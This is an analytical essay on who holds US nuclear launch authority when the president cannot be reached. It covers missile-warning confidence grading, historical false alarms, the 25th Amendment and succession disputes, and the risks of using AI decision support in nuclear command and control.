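# Delegating nuclear launch authority when leaders cannot be reached, and the role of AI decision support

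## Who may order a nuclear launch, and what AI decision support does

Every state with nuclear weapons has to decide who may order their use. In the United States, only the president may. But a president can die, fall ill or become unreachable, perhaps in the same attack that calls for a decision, so governments have to decide beforehand who would act instead and what information that person would receive. Some of that information will come from artificial intelligence, which militaries are now building into the systems that detect attacks and help commanders choose a response.

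Launch authority is the legal right to order the use of nuclear weapons, as distinct from the physical ability to fire them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to detect or assess events, make predictions, or recommend actions to a human who decides. Machine-learning software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them.

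Open sources describe the US procedure in some detail, but General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told senators in 2017 that secrecy restricted what he could say, even on points that others discuss openly (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

### From warning to firing

In *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Knight-Boyle reconstructs the sequence from documents and interviews with Kehler and other former officials. It starts with a warning, a report that an attack is or may be under way, with a stated degree of confidence. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command, to Strategic Command and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, which would later send out any launch order. Radars pick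 up long-range missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so each independently checks the other.

Warning teams give their commanders an initial assessment of how confident they are in the warning. If confidence is high enough, a conference call begins. Advisers try to confirm what is happening while more senior people join, eventually including the president. In a massive surprise attack, the officer running the command center would probably bring the president in immediately. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's senior military adviser) and the head of Strategic Command would normally take part, though any of them might be out of reach.

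When the president wants to discuss strikes, the command center convenes a formal "decision conference". A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one, ask for a new plan or wait. Strategic Command can plan a small new strike fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but a crisis would leave no time to plan one involving hundreds of weapons.

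To give the order, the president proves their identity by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The command center then converts the order into a short encrypted message containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes with their own sealed copies and, if they match, carry out the plan. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. According to Knight-Boyle, transmission could take about a minute, land-based missiles could launch two minutes after crews receive the order, and submarines would need about fifteen minutes.

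According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing on launch authority, missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles fired from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Confirmation from radar, the second kind of sensor, arrives at about minute ten, so a president could well decide without it. The time pressure comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing after an attack is detected but before the warheads land. A president may also wait until after the warheads land to respond, because US submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can take off early.

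### Sole authority and what advisers can do

Only the president may order a US nuclear strike, and the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. The National Security Council adopted this policy in 1948, and a Defense Department report to Congress reaffirmed it in 2024. Accounts of its legal basis differ slightly, though both of those cited here let the president decide alone. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle describes a policy tradition that this role legally supports.

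Advisers can influence a launch decision but cannot veto it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told the Senate committee that for long-range weapons the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the head of Strategic Command. An older edition of the briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), describes a much smaller role for the secretary than the required approval that McKeon's account could suggest. Under that description, the secretary might help confirm that the order came from the president, and an officer in the command center could do the same.

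The only firm check on a launch order is that officers must refuse it if it is illegal. The law of armed conflict requires that a strike be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and keep civilian harm in proportion. Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he would have disobeyed a president who ordered a first strike that failed the proportionality test. Kehler said yes, but conceded that reaching that point would involve a very difficult conversation. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

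How well this check works depends on who starts the conversation. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. If the president calls unprompted, the military will ask questions and has time to do so. When missiles are already on the way, there is hardly any time, and the legal review is mostly the one lawyers did months earlier on the prepared options. The leader is also most likely to be missing during such an attack.

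Some officials have tried to add checks of their own. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In the last weeks of President Trump's first term, Milley asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him. Neither man had legal power to stop an order, and it is unclear whether the officers would have waited for them.

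### Legal right and physical ability

The president can lawfully order a launch but cannot physically fire the weapons. Launch crews do that, using unlocking codes that arrive with the launch message. Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if two of the five crews turn their keys. One crew therefore cannot launch them alone, but two crews can even if the other three refuse.

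Backup arrangements give more people the physical ability to launch nuclear weapons without giving them the legal right to order a launch. An airborne command post, for instance, can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centers are out of action, but its crew gains no right to decide on a launch. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), call the legal right *de jure* authority and the physical ability *de facto* authority. Predelegation, in which a leader authorizes named subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, involves both, because a commander who is cut off from everyone needs the right and the means to launch.

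In his Senate testimony, Feaver sorted the safeguards into hardware (such as coded locks on the weapons), "software" (rules and procedures), and "wetware" (people). He thought people mattered most, then procedures, then hardware. Machine learning fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is a technology that takes over work the scheme assigns to people, such as judging an ambiguous signal or weighing options.

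### Always, never, and under civilian control

The always/never problem is the central difficulty in designing a system for ordering nuclear launches. Nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered, even after a surprise attack, or an enemy might hope to disable them by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Measures for one goal can weaken the other. A coded lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but also a loyal crew whose codes never arrive. Giving launch authority to more commanders makes the force harder to paralyse, but it also makes it more likely that a commander confused in battle will fire.

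Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, civilian control, to "always" and "never", and call the result a trilemma. Political leaders want tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others. Civilian control differs from "never" because a general who fires under valid advance orders has done nothing unauthorized, yet no elected person made the decision. It also conflicts with "always" because the more strictly a state reserves the decision to one civilian, the more an enemy gains by killing that civilian.

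Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, restate the problem as a security policy for a computer system. Authorized people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorized people must never be able to launch. Because the "always" requirement includes detection, warning software needs the same scrutiny as the locks on the weapons, since leaders can't respond to an attack they never learn of, even if the weapons work perfectly.

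### The five functions, and where AI already sits

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, set out in Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). In February 2025, some thirty specialists met in Washington to discuss where AI might fit. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) summarizes their views. The workshop did not organize its findings by function, so this table matches findings to functions only approximately.

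| Function | What it covers | AI uses and the workshop's view of them |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predictive maintenance and logistics: little risk |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for using the weapons | Preparing menus of options: higher risk |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Merging sensor data for early warning: low stakes with rule-based software, more worrying with generative AI |
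| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on using the weapons | Predicting an adversary's behaviour and other decision support: higher risk |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Verifying identities and signals: a possible benefit; launch authority itself: off limits |

The low rating for early warning is somewhat doubtful, because participants also held that AI output is safer when people can check it without time pressure, and a missile warning leaves little time for checking. The rating makes sense for simple programs that merge data streams in ways engineers can trace, but not for a learned model that judges whether an attack is real. Specialists also disagree about planning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists operational planning among the areas where AI could improve efficiency, but warns that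 some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

Whether NC3 already uses AI depends partly on how AI is defined. The workshop report says it does, mainly in early warning and signal processing, but it counts rule-based programs as "classic AI" and says only that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. He worries more about adjacent systems, such as intelligence tools and conventional command networks, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers who may not know that AI shaped it. US plans lend this concern some support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the Defense Department's strategy for linking command systems across the armed services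 relies on AI to "make sense" of incoming data and also aims to bring NC3 into the same network.

### Four roles for an AI system

An AI system could play a part in a launch decision by reporting information, recommending an action, supplying the condition that activates someone's launch authority, or ordering the launch itself. These categories are for analysis and do not come from doctrine.

A reporting system describes what is happening, such as how many objects there are, what paths they are on, and how certain the assessment is. A recommending system proposes or ranks courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws a similar distinction between tools that improve a commander's awareness and tools that reshape the decision. It places Thunderforge, a US military project that brings AI agents into planning, in the second group. The two categories overlap, because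 a report can also influence the decision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that an agent that chooses which sources to query acquires decision rights, because its choice determines the information the commander reasons from.

An AI system's role in activating someone's launch authority is easier to overlook. A leader's standing orders might let a named commander launch if nuclear weapons have struck the country and the commander cannot reach any lawful superior, and might accept an AI system's assessment as proof of the strike. The commander would gain the right to order a launch only when that assessment arrived. A human would still give the order, but the software's output would determine whether the commander had the authority to give it. Some of the real power would therefore lie with whoever set the software's threshold for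 declaring a strike, possibly years earlier and with no launch authority at all. A false detection would create authority that should not exist, and a missed strike would leave the country with nobody who may lawfully respond.

The same thing happens when a duty officer certifies the strike, because conditional authority always gives power to whoever judges the condition. But the commander can ask an officer how sure they are and what they saw, and a state can hold that officer to account. The commander also keeps a choice if the orders permit a launch but do not require it. That choice is a real safeguard if the commander has other evidence and a few minutes to look at it, but offers little protection otherwise.

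An engineer could not tell from a program's code whether it only reports information or also activates launch authority, because that depends on the recipient's orders. A "high confidence" message that merely informs a sitting president would activate the authority of a commander whose orders permit a launch on receiving it. US procedure already uses confidence assessments to decide when to call a conference, and a needless conference does little harm. Letting the same threshold authorize a launch would require adding a sentence to someone's instructions, with no change to the software.

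Most people picture AI in the role of ordering the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system during the Cold War. Kehler told senators that in the US system "nothing happens automatically". Feaver added that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought the idea foolhardy.

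### Human in, on and out of the loop

Policy documents usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the action cannot happen unless a person authorizes it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

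The middle arrangement, in which a human supervises the system and can stop a launch, is fragile for nuclear weapons. The supervisor can only act before the missiles leave, which for land-based missiles may mean within about two minutes of the order. A supervisor who needs longer than that to understand what the system is doing is out of the loop in practice, even if official procedures include them.

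Several nuclear states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the commander with the AI-certified strike is formally in the loop, and so is a president who approves the top option on a ranked list without reading the rest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people who are formally in the loop often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially when time is short or it is unclear who has authority to intervene. Its military example is a US general who consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions, which is very different from responding to a missile warning and shows reliance on a chatbot more than deference to a bad answer. Still, participants in the Washington workshop also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a launch decision with the leader missing would combine a short deadline with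 doubt about who is in charge.

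## Producing and grading a warning of attack

A warning reaches a leader, or whoever acts in the leader's place, with a grade showing how far it should be believed. The United States keeps most of its current grading procedure secret, but false alarms in 1979 and 1980 prompted an unusually frank public account. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate Armed Services Committee how the sensors and command posts worked and how often officers had met to assess a possible threat. Much of the equipment has changed since then, but the system still pairs satellites with radars.

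### What satellites and radars detect

In 1980 the warning system compared each heat source detected by infrared satellites with the patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so designers had to choose how close a match should count as a launch. The system would miss real missiles if the standard was too strict and send officers too many irrelevant reports if it was too loose. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

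According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites of that period could detect Soviet launches almost anywhere on Earth. The radars could detect only missiles fired from submarines near US shores and long-range warheads that had risen above the horizon.

In an attack, coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, including one at Thule in Greenland, would detect land-based missiles. The system uses a missile's track to project a "fan", the area where the missile could come down. The fan shows whether the missile threatens North America or is heading for a test range.

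Engineers call the pairing of satellites with radars dual phenomenology. The pairing is useful because something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. A hot spot on the ground gives a radar nothing to track, and debris falling out of orbit returns a radar echo but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Two satellites of the same design would provide a weaker check, since the same hot spot could set off both.

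Radar cannot confirm or rule out an attack with land-based missiles for the first several minutes, because the missiles are still below the horizon. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could arrive first and destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts. A radar that reports nothing may therefore have been destroyed.

### How officers grade their confidence

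In 1980 four command posts assessed warnings: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which was in charge of the bombers. The satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so their duty officers had two separately calculated displays of any attack by submarine-launched missiles. All other sensors reported only to NORAD.

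NORAD then graded its confidence in the warning as "no", "medium" or "high", according to declassified papers from the National Security Archive at George Washington University. According to one of them, a White House table from February 1977, a possible attack led to a "threat assessment conference", a telephone conference that did not include the president. If NORAD's assessment was medium or high, the call immediately became a "missile attack conference", and its most senior participant could then have the president connected without further clearance. Neither the table nor Hart and Goldwater's report gives a probability for any of the grades, so an outsider cannot tell whether "medium" meant a 10% or a 60% chance of attack.

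The best evidence of how officers graded warnings comes from June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused false attack displays. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater's investigators three reasons for disbelieving the displays: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. When the fault recurred three days later, NORAD immediately reported "no confidence" in the displays, according to a memo in the National Security Archive.

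A warning could put forces on higher alert even when officers doubted it. Bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, so a 1980 Defense Department memo, also at the National Security Archive, argued that crews had to raise their alert on any missile warning, however unlikely. Strategic Air Command narrowed this rule after the June alarms. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert crews at any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A 1980 briefing in the same archive appears to require crews to wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or for direct sensor data.

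It makes sense to demand much more confidence in a warning before launching a missile than before starting a bomber's engines, because only the launch is irreversible. Grading warnings makes this possible, provided everyone who receives a grade knows which actions it permits.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same command should both judge that an attack was under way and manage the response. They found little formal study of the question, but nobody they consulted wanted to combine the two jobs, and they recommended keeping them separate. That separation is hard to preserve when the leader cannot be reached, because an isolated commander with predelegated authority might have to grade the evidence and then act on that grade.

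### How often the alarm was raised

Most warnings never got beyond the lowest level of assessment, the "missile display conference", in which duty officers at the command posts compared their data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that a threat did or did not exist. Hart and Goldwater published these figures:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
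| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve, an increase the senators did not explain. Conferences about possible threats took place more than once a week in 1979 and two to three times a week in early 1980. An officer on this duty would have sat through many false alarms without ever seeing an attack. That experience makes people good at spotting familiar errors, but it may also teach them to expect every alarm to be false.

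All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real physical signal or a change in how staff had set up the sensors. Computer and communications faults were separate from these. NORAD guessed that such faults produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The United States therefore had no measured false-alarm rate for the computers that carried its warnings.

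Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. In October 1979, a radar detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts how the call to Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, left him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Launches from that area were not unusual, but Odom told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one missile's projected impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

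The other two conferences resulted from simulated data in a live computer, in November 1979, and the faulty chip, in June 1980. Neither involved a missile or rocket. More sensors would not have prevented either alarm, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. Officers could catch such errors only by checking the sensors' own data.

### The moon over Greenland

A much earlier alarm shows that a warning system can report near-certainty and still be wrong. On 5 October 1960 the new radar at Thule picked up the moon, and its signals to NORAD indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", as *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports. Time, describing a television re-creation a few years later, wrote of more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens.

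The radar detected a real echo, but the system misidentified it. A figure like 99.9% covers only the explanations that a system's designers have allowed for. If a program has to choose between missiles and a short list of harmless objects, and the moon is not on the list, it can report near certainty and be wrong. A machine-learning model trained on past launches and false alarms may likewise give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. The United States had no working warning satellites in 1960, so officers could not check the radar against a different kind of sensor.

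### What developers want AI to do

Missile warning was already partly automated in 1980, when the Defense Department memo called the system "semi automated" and explained that missiles fly too fast for people to combine the data from many sensors unaided. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, uses almost the same word for today's systems, which detect and track possible launches and leave people to interpret them. Machine learning would take over some of that interpretation. Most of the public evidence for its use in missile warning concerns software in development, requests to industry and proposals, and very little concerns systems in service.

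The most concrete example is machine-learning software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi does not report that the Space Force has put the software into service. She also suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, as the satellite system of 1980 did with older methods. A learned model might do this better, but its designers would still have to choose between more missed launches and more false alarms.

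There are more ambitious plans for sensor fusion, which merges data from many sensors into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Proposals were due on 24 September, so the system is still at the planning stage. Peck presents it as a tool for missile defence and does not mention nuclear warning or launch decisions.

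A false alarm in missile defence might waste a scarce interceptor. A nuclear-armed state would need far stronger evidence before using the same alert to decide on retaliation, and parts of the request are poorly suited to that. Alerts may feed "automated workflows" as well as human analysts, and direct links between machines would drive automated command systems. That would connect the assessment of an attack to the response much more closely than Hart and Goldwater wanted. The tools should also give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when data is degraded, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). Confidence scores ought to fall as the data gets worse, so requiring high confidence regardless gives contractors a reason to build software that overstates it.

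Fusion could also remove some of the clues that officers used in June 1980, when they noticed that the command posts were receiving different information and that the numbers made no sense as an attack. If one model built a single picture for every post, the same error would appear at all of them. Software that has learned to assemble coherent tracks might even turn random bad data into a plausible-looking raid.

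Another proposal is to have AI monitor the sensors for unusual readings that point to a malfunction. Equipment faults have caused several past alarms, and Agahi argues that this monitoring would help operators recognize such alarms. But an attack would also produce unusual readings, by destroying some radars and jamming others, so a program that has learned to discount erratic sensors could discount the ones under attack. It would be safer for the software to flag a sensor as doubtful and leave its data on the screen.

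Prediction is the least developed of these uses. The Defense Innovation Unit wants AI to predict space threats, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats*, and its request includes uncovering "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, also expect AI to help identify threats early by simulating threat scenarios. In principle, such a system could warn of a launch before it happened, for example by detecting unusual military activity. But radar cannot confirm the warning until a missile is launched, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks on which developers could train a model.

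Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into nuclear command systems has already begun, but their evidence is thin. It includes partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which concern research and risk assessment, not missile warning. They also rely on statements from US Strategic Command, which are clearer about what the command intends to do than about what it already uses. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes its commander telling senators in 2025 that the command "will use" machine learning to speed up human decisions. In the same statement, the commander promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing" the president's decision or carrying it out. Read literally, the promise covers the warning itself, so a fully automated alert to the president would break it.

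### What a warning is worth: an illustrative calculation

The real detection and false-alarm rates are not public, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods in which nobody attacks. If a period lasts an hour, that means one false alarm about every fourteen months, which sounds reliable. But what a warning is worth also depends on how likely an attack was before it came in, known as the prior probability. If the prior is *p*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is real:

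P(attack | warning) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

In a calm year, *p* might be 1 in a million. Over a billion such periods, there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its warnings would be real. In a grave crisis, *p* might be 1 in 1,000. Over a billion periods, the system would then detect 990,000 of a million attacks and still raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about 91% of its warnings would be real. The satellites and the alarm are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the political situation, which Agahi thinks AI systems may not understand.

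A radar might also detect 99% of attacks but give false alarms in 1% of periods, a hundred times as often as the satellites. If its errors were independent of theirs, in the calm case it would confirm about 980 of the 990 real warnings but only about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones. The chance that a confirmed warning is real would rise to about 50%.

| Evidence | Calm: prior of 1 in a million | Crisis: prior of 1 in 1,000 |
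|---|---|---|
| Satellite warning alone | about 1% | about 91% |
| Satellite warning, and an independent radar confirms it | about 50% | about 99.9% |
| Satellite warning, but a working radar that should see the missiles finds none | about 0.01% | about 9% |
| Satellite and radar both warn, through one AI model that makes the same error on both | about 1% | about 91% |

Even in a crisis, a radar that finds nothing cuts the chance of a real attack from 91% to 9%. That is a strong reason to wait for the radar result, but waiting uses up much of the time available for launch under attack.

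When one AI model interprets the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake on each, the radar appears to confirm every false alarm from the satellites, so its agreement adds no evidence. Officers would see two sensors in agreement and believe they had the protection of dual phenomenology. Partial overlap also weakens the confirmation. If the radar reading repeated half of the satellites' false alarms, the calm-time figure would rise only to about 2%, and if it repeated a tenth of them, to about 9%.

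AI could still make warnings more trustworthy. If track-sorting software cut the satellites' false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, a warning from them alone in calm times would have about a 9% chance of being real instead of 1%. But confirmation from the much cruder independent radar raises the figure to 50%, so a state would lose more than it gained if it gave up that independence to get the better software. Using a separate model for each sensor would help, although the models might still share errors if they were trained on the same past launches. Officers would also need to see each sensor's data without the AI's interpretation, much as the command posts of 1980 saw direct sensor data alongside NORAD's analysis.

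Predictive software would change the prior in the calculation. If a forecast persuaded officers that the chance of attack had risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, they would judge the same satellite alarm probably real instead of almost certainly false, even though the satellites had detected nothing more. If the forecast drew on the satellite data, the officers would also be counting the same evidence twice.

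## Establishing that the leader is unavailable, and who takes over

An officer who calls the president about a warning and gets no answer cannot tell from the silence whether the president is dead, unconscious, cut off or slow to reach a telephone. The law treats each case differently and gives launch authority to someone else in only some of them.

### Four kinds of unavailability

Death is the simplest case in law. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, the vice president becomes president when the president dies, without a vote or a declaration. Somebody still has to establish that the president is dead, and early reports can be wrong. On 30 March 1981, a gunman wounded President Reagan and his press secretary, James Brady. Brady survived, but officials in the White House Situation Room heard that he had died and paused to pray for him. According to the Reagan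 Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)* (1981), they then learned that nobody had confirmed the report.

Incapacity includes unconsciousness, paralysis and severe mental impairment. Launch authority transfers only after a written declaration, either by the president or by the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet. The incapacity can be brief. Senator Birch Bayh, the main drafter of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, gave the example of a president who is unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles are flying toward the country.

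When communications fail, the president may be healthy but unreachable, and lawyers have not settled whether this counts as "inability". *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale, 2018) records that Bayh told the Senate the word meant an impairment of the president's faculties. A communications failure would not meet that definition. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), however, argues that inability can cover a president who has been kidnapped. A kidnapped president may also be healthy, so the same argument could apply to one stranded in a bunker without a working line. The Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*.

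A president who is in contact but has not decided still holds launch authority, which includes the choice to wait. However, delay and lost communications look the same for the first few minutes, which may be most of the time available.

| Situation | Who may declare it in the United States | Who then holds launch authority |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Nobody needs to | The vice president, as the new president |
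| Incapacity the president admits or expects | The president, in writing | The vice president, as acting president |
| Incapacity the president cannot or will not declare | The vice president and at least 8 of the 15 department heads, in writing | The vice president, as acting president |
| Lost communications | No clear public rule; possibly the same group | The president, unless that group acts |
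| Simple delay | Nobody | The president |

### How the 25th Amendment transfers power

The original Constitution passed the president's powers to the vice president in a case of "inability" but did not specify who would decide whether the president was unable to serve. President Garfield lay disabled for eleven weeks after an assassin shot him in July 1881. His vice president, Chester Arthur, stayed in New York to avoid looking like a usurper. The National Constitution Center explains that people came to see such a gap as irresponsible once the country had nuclear weapons. In 1958 President Eisenhower made an agreement with Vice President Nixon to cover it, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment later put a procedure into law.

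Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets the president voluntarily transfer power to the vice president by writing to two leaders of Congress: the Speaker, who heads the House of Representatives, and the Senate's president pro tempore, who presides there when the vice president is away. The vice president then acts as president until the president takes the powers back with a second letter. The president needs nobody's consent for either letter.

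Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers involuntary transfers, and nobody has used it. The vice president and a majority of the department heads send the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate a declaration that the president is unable to serve. The president can reply that no inability exists. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to contest this. If they do, Congress has up to 21 days to decide, and keeping the vice president in charge requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Neale reads the text as leaving the vice president in charge during the four days as well, so a president who had fully recovered could be without launch authority for up to four days even if nobody contested the recovery.

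None of this suits a missile attack that may last 30 minutes, because the vice president would have to reach eight department heads, agree on a text with them and send it. Experts also disagree about when the transfer takes effect. Just Security puts it at the moment the letter is sent, while Neale thinks the wording suggests that the Speaker and the president pro tempore must receive it. On Neale's reading, an attack that killed either of them could block the transfer. A rule for nuclear emergencies should therefore take effect on sending, or name substitute recipients.

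Congress may replace the department heads with another body but has never created one. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *FAQs* describe a proposed commission of 17 members, mostly doctors and former senior officials, which would have 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 to report. That timetable might work for dementia, but it is too slow for deciding who should respond to a warning of attack.

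Section 4 also depends on having a vice president who can act. If neither a president nor a vice president is able to serve, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 passes the powers to the Speaker, then to the president pro tempore, then to Cabinet members in the order Congress created their departments. A Speaker must resign from Congress before acting as president. The act covers cases where both leaders are alive but disabled, but it does not specify who decides that they are disabled.

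### The military chain and the notes of 1964

The secretary of defense is sixth in line for the presidency, after the vice president, the two congressional leaders and the secretaries of state and the treasury, but comes directly after the president in the military chain of command. This difference does not matter as long as a president is giving orders. If the president and vice president are both missing, the Speaker of the House is next under the law of succession, but officers used to taking orders through the Pentagon may look to the secretary instead.

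A note from 4 March 1964 shows that senior officials once planned to follow the military chain of command. President Johnson was meeting the Joint Chiefs of Staff to discuss secret advance orders for using nuclear weapons. His military aide, General Chester Clifton, wrote that if commanders were "unable to get President", the vice president would be in charge, and if there was "no V.P.", then "the power is in McNamara's hands" (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). Robert McNamara was secretary of defense. The vice presidency was vacant at the time because Johnson had succeeded Kennedy just over three months earlier, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency.

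Burr attributes the discrepancy to the idea of a "National Command Authority", which officials understood to mean the president and the secretary of defense. The conflict may also be smaller than it appears, because Clifton wrote about failing to *reach* the president, and the Succession Act does not give the Speaker any power just because the president is out of contact. McNamara's power would have filled a gap in the law if Johnson had been alive but unreachable, but would have displaced the Speaker if Johnson had been dead. The notes do not separate the two cases, and a commander in a bunker might not have been able to tell which one applied.

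The notes are one aide's handwritten summary, and the government has released the orders only with most of the text removed. The notes are good evidence of what the people in the room assumed, but weaker evidence of what commanders' instructions required.

### The Reagan shooting

The best-documented case of an unavailable president is the afternoon of 30 March 1981, when Ronald Reagan was shot and went into surgery under general anaesthetic. It is well documented because Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded the discussions in the Situation Room. The Hoover Institution (2001) published his account with long extracts from the recording. Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas in an aircraft without secure voice communications. About an hour after the shooting, Edwin Meese, a senior aide at the hospital, telephoned to say that in Bush's absence "the national command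 authority" rested with the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger.

Secretary of State Alexander Haig, however, told a colleague, "The helm is right here," meaning his own chair. He told reporters that the constitutional order ran from the president to the vice president to the secretary of state, leaving out the Speaker and the president pro tempore. When Weinberger later said that he held command authority until Bush arrived, Haig told him to read the Constitution and added that they could reach Bush whenever they wanted.

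Others in the room tried to reconcile the two claims. In the Reagan Library transcript, an unidentified speaker seems to tell Weinberger that he has "the command authority" while Haig has "the succession authority". Someone else asks what the Constitution requires when "the right man" is not available to decide, and another asks whether they can get that checked. Eventually somebody says that the Speaker of the House comes next, followed by Senator Strom Thurmond, the president pro tempore.

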